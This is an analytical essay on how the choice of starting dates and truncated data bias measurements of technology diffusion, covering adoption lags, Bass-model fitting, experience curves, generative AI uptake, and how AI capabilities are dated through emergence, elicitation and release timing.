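Some of the estimated lags are negative. Fink and colleagues reject an estimate as implausible only if the estimated arrival is more than ten years before the technology's invention, so lags as low as minus 10 years can remain. For 4G, at least a tenth of the countries have an estimated arrival a year or more before the first commercial launch.

A negative lag can mean that the estimated arrival date is too early or that the invention date is too late. For 4G, dating the launch one year earlier would raise the average lag from 2 years to 3, an increase of 50 percent. Fink and colleagues estimate the trend from the logarithm of the lag, so their estimate depends on proportional changes like this one.

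The trend uses only 1,237 of the 1,275 accepted estimates, presumably because the other 38 are zero or negative and so have no logarithm. Those 38 make up about 8 percent of the estimates for technologies invented after 1990, but under 3 percent for earlier ones. Leaving them out makes the recent technologies look slightly slower, so the trend understates any acceleration.

### Countries that have not adopted yet

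Right truncation biases estimates in the opposite direction because the data end before the slow cases are complete, as with the video recorders and mobile phones that had not yet reached peak sales. Suppose a technology reaches countries at an even pace over 40 years, so the true average lag is 20 years. A researcher who measures after 14 years will see only lags shorter than 14 years, which average 7. The newest technology would therefore appear to spread fastest even if every technology spread at the same pace.

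The 4G data end in 2023, 14 years after the Norwegian launch, so they cannot contain a lag longer than that. Almost all the accepted estimates (99 percent) are 4 years or less, far below this limit. But the accepted estimates cover only 32 countries. For 2G, only 23 of the 110 countries with data have an accepted estimate. Countries where a network arrived late have had less time to produce a usable curve, so they may be more likely to lack an accepted estimate.

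WIPO handles this problem more carefully in another part of its report, which measures how quickly inventors in other countries cite a patent. It checks whether each patent receives its first foreign citation within five years, and leaves out the most recent years because the data are incomplete.

Adoption lags can also be compared over a fixed window. Among the accepted estimates, 3G reached about 90 percent of countries within ten years of its launch, while PCs and mobile phones reached fewer than 10 percent within ten years of 1973. The window is the same length for all three, so slow countries that have yet to adopt cannot explain the difference. But the starting points differ, because 3G is counted from its commercial launch and the other two from an earlier point.

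### How much acceleration is left

The long-run acceleration doesn't depend on a few doubtful dates. The table groups the 31 technologies by the invention years Fink and colleagues use and gives the simple average lag for each group.

| Years of invention | Number of technologies | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1779–1840 | 6 | 82 |
| 1855–1892 | 6 | 51 |
| 1903–1924 | 6 | 40 |
| 1950–1978 | 9 | 23 |
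| 1983–2009 | 4 | 6 |

The average for 1950–1978 would match that of the earliest group only if those inventions were dated 59 years earlier, which would put the invention of the PC in 1914. But the final drop, from 23 years to 6, is more sensitive to the choice of dates. Dating each of the last four technologies 14 years earlier, as Novak does for the internet, would raise their average to 20 years.

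The trend in adoption lags also depends on which technologies are included and which first year each is given. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 31 average lags shows them falling by about 1.2 percent with each later year of invention, close to Fink and colleagues' estimate. Leaving out the three mobile generations, dating the internet from 1969 and dating wind power from 1957 reduces this to about 0.9 percent. At that rate, lags would still fall by about 60 percent over a century.

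Fink and colleagues also estimate the trend separately for technologies invented before and after 1990. The annual decline is 0.9 percent for the earlier technologies and 5.7 percent for the later ones. The later group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, so the apparent sixfold increase in the rate of acceleration reflects how quickly phone companies rolled out three successive upgrades.

The estimated lags for older technologies may be too long. At least half of the countries in the tractor data have the same estimated lag, 69 years, which puts the arrival of tractors in 1961. The estimated arrival dates for fertilizer also cluster in 1961, which suggests that the records began that year (left truncation) and that the technologies arrived earlier.

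### Measures that need no invention date

Another way to compare technologies is to measure the time between two levels of use. Novak did this for television, which went from 2 percent of American households in 1949 to 59 percent in 1954. The result depends on the two levels chosen, but not on whether we count television as starting with Baird.

Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* makes the comparison for three technologies in American households.

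| Technology | Years from 10% to 25% of households | Years from 25% to 75% of households |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 | 6 |
| Television | 4 | 5 |
| Personal computer | 9 | 15 |

PCs took 24 years to go from 10 to 75 percent adoption, twice as long as radio and more than twice as long as television. Three products are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that not every new technology spreads faster than the last.

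A larger study did find acceleration. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, analysed 31 electrical products in American homes between 1923 and 1996. He fitted a logistic curve, a standard S-curve, to each:

share(t) = M / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

M is the highest share the product will eventually reach, a sets the curve's position in time, and b sets its speed. The share is 10 percent of M when a + bt equals −ln 9, and 90 percent of M when a + bt equals ln 9. The rise from 10 to 90 percent of M therefore takes (2 ln 9)/b, or about 4.4/b, regardless of the invention date.

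The estimated time for a product to go from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum adoption was 13.8 years if it reached 5 percent of households in 1946, and 6.9 years if it reached 5 percent in 1980. Diffusion speed thus doubled in 34 years, an increase of roughly 2 percent a year.

Van den Bulte could explain almost all of this increase in speed by rising incomes, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale, and no trend remained after he accounted for them. Consumers in 1980 took up new products faster than consumers in 1946, but largely because they were richer and the products were different. His finding gives little support to the idea that technology inherently spreads faster over time.

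The two studies seem to disagree about PCs partly because they measured adoption differently. Van den Bulte, who puts PCs among the faster products, measured progress towards each product's estimated maximum, while Reaction Wheel used fixed percentages of all households. If a researcher in 1996 expected PCs to stop at 40 percent of households, "10 to 90 percent" of that maximum would mean going from 4 to 36 percent of households. Van den Bulte also found that radio and television spread unusually fast, so the PC looks slower when compared with them.

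Reaction Wheel proposes that adoption speed rises and falls in cycles. The first products of a new wave, such as electrification or information technology, spread slowly because the necessary infrastructure and habits are missing. Later products spread quickly because both are in place. If this is right, a chart that begins with the first IT products in the 1970s will show acceleration, while one that begins with television will show a slowdown first. Which technology comes first on the chart then matters as much as the first year chosen for each technology.

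Another test is to measure how many years earlier the United States had the same level of use as another country. Vietnam, for instance, reached the American PC level of 1980 in 1994, a delay of 14 years. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. This comparison requires knowing only whether a technology came before or after 1925, so it is strong evidence that technologies now spread between countries more quickly than they did in the nineteenth century.

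### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

The best-known comparison of generative AI with earlier technologies comes from the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. In August and November 2024, they surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, using questions modelled on those the US government had asked about computers since 1984. They report in the February 2025 version of their paper that 39.6 percent used generative AI and that about 27 percent of workers used it for their jobs.

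If each technology is dated from its first mass-market product, the PC starts with the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet with its opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and generative AI with ChatGPT in November 2022. About 25 percent of workers used a computer three years after the IBM PC came out, so adoption at work looked about as fast for PCs as for generative AI. Overall adoption was faster for generative AI, since only about 20 percent of people used a PC after three years or the internet after two.

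The single rule avoids Vox's mistake, but Bick and colleagues point out that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year, computers would have taken seven years to reach 25 percent of workers, which would make the adoption of generative AI look faster by comparison. They prefer to start with the IBM PC, the first computer to sell more than a million units. They also say they chose the dates partly based on ChatGPT's answers to questions about the first mass-market products.

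People can recognise a mass-market product only after many others have bought it, so the rule also tends to place the starting point just before rapid growth and leave out the slow years.

The results have changed even though the rule for choosing the first year has not. An October 2025 revision by Bick and colleagues raised the adoption estimate for late 2024 from 39.6 to 45 percent, but still described adoption at work as equal in speed to the PC's. The version published in the journal *Management Science*, also titled *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, keeps the 45 percent estimate but describes adoption at work as faster than the PC's. In July 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still described the two as equally fast.

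Comparing how long each technology took to rise between the same two levels of use can check the overall result. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts generative AI use at 54.6 percent three years after ChatGPT's release. If fewer than 20 percent of adults used generative AI before ChatGPT, the rise from 20 to 55 percent took less than three years. Internet use went from 20 to 60 percent in five years, so at an even pace the same rise would have taken a little over four years. Computer use went from 20 percent in 1984 to 70 percent in 2003, so at an even pace the same rise would have taken about 13 years.

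Generative AI therefore keeps a large lead over the PC and a smaller one over the internet, although the internet figures cover people of all ages. Bick and colleagues suggest cost is part of the reason. A PC was expensive, and going online required a modem and a subscription, but anyone who already had a device and a connection could try ChatGPT for free.

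## Diffusion curves fitted without their early years

Records of sales and use often begin years after a product's launch, and forecasters usually fit a curve to the years they have. The effect of missing the early years, called left truncation, depends on the curve and on whether the figures include people who adopted the product before the records began.

### A curve with no beginning

The logistic curve that Van den Bulte fitted to household products, M/(1 + e^−(a + bt)), still works well when the data start late. As with a straight line or an exponential, counting time from a different year changes only the curve's position. Counting from 1950 instead of 1900 replaces a with a + 50b but does not change the growth parameter b or the ceiling M. The rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling still takes 4.39/b years, or 11 years if b is 0.4.

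The logistic curve approaches zero going back in time but never reaches it, so fitting it doesn't require a launch date. If the early years are missing but the later figures still show the total share of adopters, the analyst is fitting the same curve to fewer points. This makes the estimates less precise, but a late start alone doesn't shift them in a particular direction.

### The Bass model

Marketing researchers more often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It does have a launch date. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give its equation as

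dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have adopted by time t, starting from zero at launch. Those who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of p + qF. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much existing adopters influence everyone else. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, the rate is 1 percent a year at launch and 21 percent a year once half the market has adopted. New adoptions peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, which here is 9.0 years. If p is zero, the equation describes a logistic curve with b = q.

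Now suppose that sales records begin at time s, when a share F(s) has already adopted, and the analyst treats that moment as the launch. The analyst sees only later buyers, so the measured share is

G = (F − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Rearranging gives F = F(s) + (1 − F(s))G, and also 1 − F = (1 − F(s))(1 − G). Substituting both into Bass's equation and dividing by 1 − F(s) gives

dG/dt = (1 − G)(p + qF(s) + q(1 − F(s))G)

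Adoption counted only from time s follows another Bass curve, with p' = p + qF(s), q' = q(1 − F(s)), and a market 1 − F(s) times the original size. The model therefore fits the truncated data as well as it would fit the complete data, so a good fit doesn't show that the launch date is right.

If a tenth of eventual buyers are missing from the example above, p' is 0.05 and q' is 0.36. The coefficient of imitation falls by only a tenth, but the coefficient of innovation is five times too high. Peak adoption seems to come 4.8 years after launch instead of 9.0. A company relying on these estimates would overestimate how much of the product's early success came from advertising rather than word of mouth.

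The calendar date of the peak doesn't move, because the first tenth of buyers took 4.2 years to adopt, which is exactly the difference between 9.0 and 4.8 years. The sum p + q also stays at 0.41. Only the quantities that depend on when the product started are wrong.

Missing early years can make a fitted curve show innovators that did not exist. If a purely logistic process, with p = 0 and q = 0.4, loses its first 5 percent of adopters, the fitted curve has p' = 0.02 and q' = 0.38, which are ordinary values for a consumer product. Kohli and colleagues report that Bass's original study of 11 durable goods found averages of 0.0167 for p and 0.33 for q. A logistic process with 4.8 percent of its adopters missing could produce the same values. Kohli and colleagues also describe a convention, following Bass, of counting time from when sales reach 1 to 3 percent of their peak or cumulative level,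 which deliberately leaves out some early buyers. A positive p is therefore weak evidence of independent adoption unless the data go back to the launch, although this does not show that Bass's innovators were an artefact.

### How often the early years are missing

For 26 of the 32 household products that Kohli and colleagues studied, the sales data used to fit the curve begin after the launch year, and for 17 they begin at least five years after. The average delay is six years. The longest is for freezers, which launched in 1929 but have data only from 1946.

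Data that start late need not cause an error if the analyst still counts time from the true launch. Kohli and colleagues seem to have done this for refrigerators, which were launched in 1913 but have data only from 1921. Their estimates, p = 0.00018 and q = 0.305, imply a peak 24.4 years after the start, close to the 24 years after launch that they record. On this curve, only 0.6 percent of eventual buyers had a refrigerator by 1921. Missing a given share of early buyers inflates p by a larger factor when the true p is smaller. Here, counting time from 1921 would have raised p to 0.0021, more than eleven times as high, and cut the time to peak to 16.4 years.

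The delays are also longer for older products, averaging 8.4 years for those launched before 1950 and 3.0 for those launched later. This affects estimates of how much diffusion has sped up. Among the 28 products with a known peak, the older ones took 23.8 years from launch to peak sales and the newer ones 12.1. Counting from the first year of data reduces these to 15.4 and 8.1. The gap shrinks from about 12 years to 7, but the older products took nearly twice as long by either measure.

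Muller and Peres, in *Innovation Diffusion*, describe several studies in which p and q stay constant across successive generations of a product, alongside other evidence that diffusion has accelerated. They favour an explanation from a 2009 study of 12 product categories that they wrote with Stefan Stremersch. Later generations had the same growth parameters but took less time to reach take-off, the point at which rapid growth begins. The Bass model assumes that people start influencing each other immediately, so it has no term for a long slow period beforehand. Two products can therefore have similar p and q even if one took years longer to take off. An analyst who looks only at the fitted parameters will miss an acceleration that happened before take-off.

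### Recovering the missing adopters

*The Virtual Bass Model and the Left-Hand Data-Truncation Bias* (Jiang, Bass and Bass, 2006) addresses the bias that comes from fitting diffusion curves without their early years. Frank Bass co-wrote it 37 years after publishing the original model.

If the launch date is known, the analyst can correct for the missing years by extending the fitted curve back from the first year of data to the launch. The curve counts only adopters after that first year, so it falls below zero, and how far below zero it is at launch equals the number of missing adopters. In the worked example, extending the curve back 4.2 years gives minus 10 for every 100 eventual buyers. Adding those 10 back gives the full market, from which the analyst can calculate the original p and q.

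This makes the estimate of p depend on the launch date again. If the analyst dates the launch a year too early, p comes out at 0.0067 instead of 0.01, a third too low, while q comes out at 0.403, less than 1 percent too high. Choosing a trial sale rather than the national launch as the product's start could therefore change p, the coefficient of innovation, a great deal but barely change q, the coefficient of imitation.

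Even if the launch date is unknown, the missing share can be at most p'/(p' + q'), or about 12 percent in this example, because p cannot be negative. The true q must lie between 0.36 and 0.41, and the true p between zero and 0.05. These limits assume that the product followed a Bass curve throughout, which would not be true if there was a long wait before take-off.

Analysts who fit a curve to sales records go wrong when they treat the first recorded sale as the first sale. Ownership surveys avoid much of this problem because they include early adopters even if nobody recorded when they bought. If 8 percent of households already own a television in the first survey, the analyst can start the curve at 8 percent.

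### Data that stop too soon

Data that end too early cause a different bias. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) fitted the Bass model to 12 innovations, then added later observations to see how the estimates changed. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated market size rose by about 5 percent, q fell by about 10 percent and p rose by about 15 percent.

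They got similar changes with simulated data that did follow a Bass curve, so the wrong model wasn't the cause. Early data contain too little information to separate the three parameters, because a small market with strong imitation looks much like a large market with weaker imitation until growth slows. The fitted ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data. In situations typical of marketing, the estimates of market size and p could each be 20 percent too low and the estimate of q 30 percent too high.

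The table applies these biases to the earlier example and compares them with the effect of a late start.

| | True curve | First 10% of adopters missing | Data stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of innovation, p | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.008 |
| Coefficient of imitation, q | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Eventual adopters (true number = 100) | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Years from assumed launch to peak | 9.0 | 4.8 | 7.9 |

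Starting the data too late and ending it too early push p and q in opposite directions, but both make the market look too small and the peak too early. Adding later years helps only when the data ended too early. A series that treats 1921 as the refrigerator's launch will give the wrong p no matter how many later years the analyst adds.

Adding later data doesn't always change the estimates in the direction Van den Bulte and Lilien found. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* repeats the exercise with a more flexible model, in which some consumers are more willing to adopt than others. If adoption has a longer late tail than the Bass model allows, adding later data lowers p and raises q. If the tail is shorter, p rises and q falls, as Van den Bulte and Lilien found. A forecaster therefore can't correct an early forecast with a standard adjustment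 of 20 or 30 percent.

### Imitation that isn't there

Researchers with data on individual adopters often use hazard models, which estimate the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so in the next short period. They may take a rise in this chance over time as evidence of social contagion, meaning that people adopt because others have. *Tricked by Truncation* (Van den Bulte and Iyengar, 2011) shows that leaving out people who had not adopted when the data ended can by itself produce such a rise.

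A simple case shows how. Suppose everyone adopts at a constant rate h, with no influence on each other, and the researcher keeps only those who adopted within T years. Everyone in the sample must adopt before T, so those who are still waiting near the end seem to be in a hurry. The apparent rate at time t is

h / (1 − e^−h(T − t))

If the true adoption rate, h, is constant at 10 percent a year and the window is ten years, the apparent rate is 16 percent a year at the start, 25 percent halfway through, and more than 100 percent by year nine. At that last rate, the average remaining person would adopt in less than a year.

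Van den Bulte and Iyengar also found that this right truncation makes fixed characteristics of the adopters seem less important than they are. They tested four remedies, and only one protected against both errors. It corrects the likelihood function, the formula that measures how well a model fits, to allow for the missing people. Studies of adoption lags run the same risk if they include only countries where a technology has already arrived. Where the records exist, the simplest precaution is to keep the non-adopters in the data and mark them as not having adopted yet.

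### Experience curves with missing output

Early years are also missing when researchers relate progress to production instead of time. An experience curve describes how a product's cost falls as its makers gain experience, measured by the total they have produced so far. In its standard form, cost falls by the same percentage each time that total doubles. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) defines this percentage, the learning rate, as 1 − 2^b, where b is the slope of the curve when both cost and total output are on logarithmic scales. The learning rate was 20 percent for the aircraft in Theodore Wright's original 1936 study.

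Leaving out early output makes the estimated learning rate too low. Suppose a factory has a true learning rate of 20 percent and made 1,000 units before anyone kept records. It makes 500 in the first recorded year, and the recorded total eventually reaches 7,000. True cumulative output has gone from 1,500 to 8,000, or 2.4 doublings, and cost has fallen by 42 percent. But recorded cumulative output has gone from 500 to 7,000, or 3.8 doublings. Spreading the same fall in cost over more doublings gives a learning rate of 13 percent.

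This also affects forecasts. If true output then grows eightfold to 64,000, cost will fall to 51 percent of its current level. The analyst, using recorded output and the lower learning rate, expects it to fall only to 64 percent.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates the output that came before the first recorded year for 51 products and technologies. It assumes that production had always grown at the rate g seen in the data. If output in the first recorded year is Q, output in the earlier years adds up to Q/(1 + g) + Q/(1 + g)² + ..., which equals Q/g.

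The correction for unrecorded early output adds only 2.7 years' worth of production for solar panels, whose production grew by about 37 percent a year, but about 125 years' worth for milk, whose production grew by 0.8 percent a year. The milk series covers 78 years and measures performance instead of cost. With the correction, cumulative output does not quite double over that period, and the learning rate is 83 percent. Counting only recorded output would give nearly seven doublings and, judging from the first and last years, a learning rate of about 20 percent.

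Neither figure for milk deserves much trust. Lafond and colleagues say that the correction may or may not be meaningful, depending on the product, and nobody knows whether milk production had always grown at 0.8 percent a year. But the annual rate of improvement, about 2 percent, does not depend on the missing output. When output grows steadily, a forecast based on the annual trend does about as well as an experience curve, as Lafond and colleagues found for most of their products. A forecaster can then use the annual trend to predict the cost in ten years without estimating the early output. The learning rate is still needed to predict what would happen if a government paid for production to double sooner.

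### AI series that begin late

Counts of AI users raise the same problems as counts of refrigerator buyers. Bick and colleagues' surveys of generative AI began in August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers asked who was using generative AI, so their counts included people who had started earlier. An analyst with data only on new sign-ups from August 2024 onwards would overestimate p and put the peak too close to the start.

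Capability scores are different because a score is a level, not a count of new arrivals. If the first model tested on a benchmark gets 30 percent of the questions right, that level is already in the data and doesn't need to be reconstructed. If scores follow a logistic curve, a benchmark series that begins late will still give the right b, although with fewer points.

The Bass distortion returns if the analyst subtracts the first score from later ones. If scores rise from 30 to 60 percent, for example, the same calculation as for G above shows that AI has closed 43 percent of the gap that remained when the test came out. A logistic rise then looks like a Bass curve with p' = 0.3b, so progress seems to have started abruptly on the day the test was released. The coefficients also lose their meaning, because there is no population of models that improve by imitating those that already have.

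Charts that relate AI performance to cumulative spending or computing power can have the same fault as an experience curve that starts late. The error is smaller when growth is fast. If annual spending had always tripled each year, total spending before the first recorded year would equal only half of that year's spending, and after a few more years leaving it out would hardly matter.

The warning about data that stop early applies to AI most directly where forecasters estimate a ceiling. Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that separates the capabilities of base models from those gained through training in reasoning. They put the steepest growth in base-model capabilities just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. They expected overall capabilities to level off soon. In adoption studies, fitted ceilings tend to be close to the last observation.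 Forecasters can check a ceiling on adoption against the number of households, but they have no equivalent figure for time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises METR's method but describes the growth on its chart as exponential up to the last entry, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in May 2026, six months after the end of the data Ge and colleagues used.

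## When an AI capability can be said to appear

An AI capability usually has no launch date, unlike a product such as a refrigerator, because companies release models with many abilities at once and people spend the following months finding out what each model can do. At least seven events could serve as the starting point.

| Event | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | Can AI do the task at all? |
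| First score above chance | When did measurable progress on the task begin? |
| First reliable performance | When could people hand the task over to AI? |
| First discovery that an existing model could already do it | How far did people underestimate the models they had? |
| Completion of training | How fast are developers' methods improving, and what could a thief steal? |
| First internal use | When could the capability speed up the developer's own research? |
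| Public release | When could it affect customers, workers and criminals? |

### First successes and lucky guesses

A first demonstration needs only one success, so its date depends partly on luck and on how often people try. A system that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, but AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006 because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

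Random guessing can also produce a score above chance. On a true-or-false test with 100 questions, a model that guesses has an 18 percent chance of getting at least 55 right. If ten such models take the test, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will do so. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored about 55 percent on practice questions from Word in Context, a test of word meanings on which guessing gets 50 percent. The model did not repeat this result on the official test questions.

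### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On their charts, scores stay near chance as models grow and then climb steeply. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and more than four times as much computation. On the Word in Context benchmark, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

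If such jumps are real, a capability has a natural starting point, but nobody can predict it by extrapolating from smaller models. However, Wei and colleagues called the threshold "not an immutable property of the ability" and expected better training data to lower it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead, it improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that every GPT-3 model they could query did better than chance at arithmetic, which moves the first above-chance score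 back to the smallest of them, with 350 million parameters.

A smooth improvement can look sudden. Suppose, for example, that a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. Under the same assumptions, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. The table shows both results, with s = 0.5, for a model whose accuracy per step rises by five percentage points a year.

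| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 4% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 12% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 36% | 13.5 |

Accuracy per step improves at a constant pace, but success on the whole task rises by 3 percentage points in the first year and 24 in the third. If the capability is said to begin at 10 percent success, it begins 1.8 years in. A small test makes the beginning look later still, since the year-0 model would probably score zero on a test of 50 such tasks.

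Real models can do worse than this formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and gave them all the numbers and instructions they needed. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, it would have taken 69 steps for more than half its runs to contain a mistake. This is partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

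### What later experiments found

The scoring explanation doesn't cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where models don't write long answers that could be slightly wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on two such tests using continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. The jump remained under these measures, and it came when the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

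*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) offers a reason why scores can stay flat before a jump. As models grow, their scores on easy questions rise, dip and rise again, while their scores on hard questions fall before they rise. At first these movements cancel out in the average, so an analyst who looks only at the average would date the start of progress too late.

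The most informative experiments involve training the same model many times. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's initial state and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to add long numbers and those that hadn't. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created them. But the proportion of models that learned to add rose gradually with size. Developers usually train only one model at each size, so a sudden jump on their charts may occur because a smaller model had an unlucky training run and the next size up had a lucky one.

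*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when models learn a task within individual training runs. It covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. The timing of this rise varied between runs, but it came earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some runs at smaller sizes never did.

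Together, these studies show that all-or-nothing scoring can turn smooth improvement into an apparent jump, but that some jumps are real changes in an individual model. The size at which a jump occurs depends partly on chance, so it is a poor starting point for a capability unless someone has repeated the training. Nobody has done this for the largest models, because each run costs too much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

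### How reliable is reliable enough

For most practical purposes, the important date is when AI starts doing a task reliably. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40 percent. A researcher might say the capability appeared during that period, while a company that needs 99 percent reliability would say it had not.

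A model may complete a task half the time years before it completes it reliably. To complete a 20-step task half the time, a model can make an error on 3.4 percent of steps. To complete it 90 percent of the time, it must cut this to 0.5 percent, and for 99 percent, to 0.05 percent. If the error rate halves every year, going from 50 to 90 percent success takes 2.7 years, and going from 50 to 99 percent takes about 6. Users who can easily check the result and try again can start using the model at the earlier date, but those who can't, such as a hospital that runs the task unsupervised, need to wait for the later one.

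### What an existing model could already do

People sometimes discover a capability in a model that has been available for months. Elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do, can therefore give a capability an earlier date.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) shows how much prompting can affect results on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In an earlier independent evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and submitted the one it judged best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent and xAI's Grok-4 21.4 percent. Huang and Yang instead prompted each model to write a solution, improve it, look for errors and correct them. They accepted a proof only after it had passed the check five times.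 Both models solved five of the six problems with this procedure.

The prompt for writing solutions contained a request for rigour but no hints about particular problems. Independent evaluators found that the same procedure raised Gemini's score on a contest for university students from 57.7 to 94.5 percent.

Both companies had released these models before the Olympiad. If the ability belongs to the model, it dates from the end of training. One could object that the procedure was itself an advance, and that nobody could use the ability until someone had written the procedure. The end of training is the better date for measuring progress in training, while the date the procedure was written is better for measuring what users could do.

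Testing models with only minimal tools can date a given level of performance at least one model generation too late. The UK AI Security Institute compared models with minimal tools to agents with the best scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and break up a task. In late 2024, scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by almost 40 percent. New models with minimal tools had historically failed to match even the previous generation's best agent.

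That gap had narrowed in the institute's latest tests, possibly because developers had not yet had time to build good scaffolds for the newest models. This resembles right truncation, because the newest models' later, better results are missing from the data, so recent progress looks slower than it is. The opposite error is to test new models with the best current tools but keep the old scores for old models, which makes progress look faster than it is.

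Further training is harder to interpret because it changes the model. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not keep a running total for even four steps, while R1, a version trained to reason before answering, managed over 100. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training elicits a capability if the model could already produce the behaviour and training makes it more reliable, and creates one if training extends the range of behaviour the model can produce. Only elicitation justifies dating the capability back to the original model.

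*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a possible test. Researchers briefly train a small random share of a model's parameters and compare the result with training all of them. They then do the same with similar models that they believe lack the behaviour. If the first model needs much less change than the others to show the behaviour, it probably had it already.

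Some cases are ambiguous. Baherwani and colleagues made a capability appear earlier by copying attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on, from one saved version of a model into the version saved just before it. The earlier version could evidently use these patterns but had not learned them, so this is weak evidence that it already had the capability.

Elicitation also has no natural limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible. Anyone who claims that a model "could already do" something should therefore state how much prompting, computation and training it took.

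### Training, internal use and release

The end of training, the first internal use and the public release can be months apart, and they don't always come in that order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, before the final version existed. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model but gave it only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. On 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use began, it released Claude Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as a public version with safeguards. Any of these three dates could be the starting point for this level of capability.

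Other gaps are less well documented. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with AI help, outside testers received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release. OpenAI's own staff may have had it earlier. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) states that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023. Companies also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release. These cases are too few to show whether the gap is growing.

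A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it would not affect the measured growth rate, but a growing delay would make progress look slower when measured by release dates. Suppose a company finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first one month after finishing it and the second four months after. The releases are 27 months apart, so a doubling time of 7 months measured by completion dates becomes about 7.9 months measured by release dates.

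Whether a capability is dated from its development or its public release may matter more in future. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and 20 percent expected a public release.

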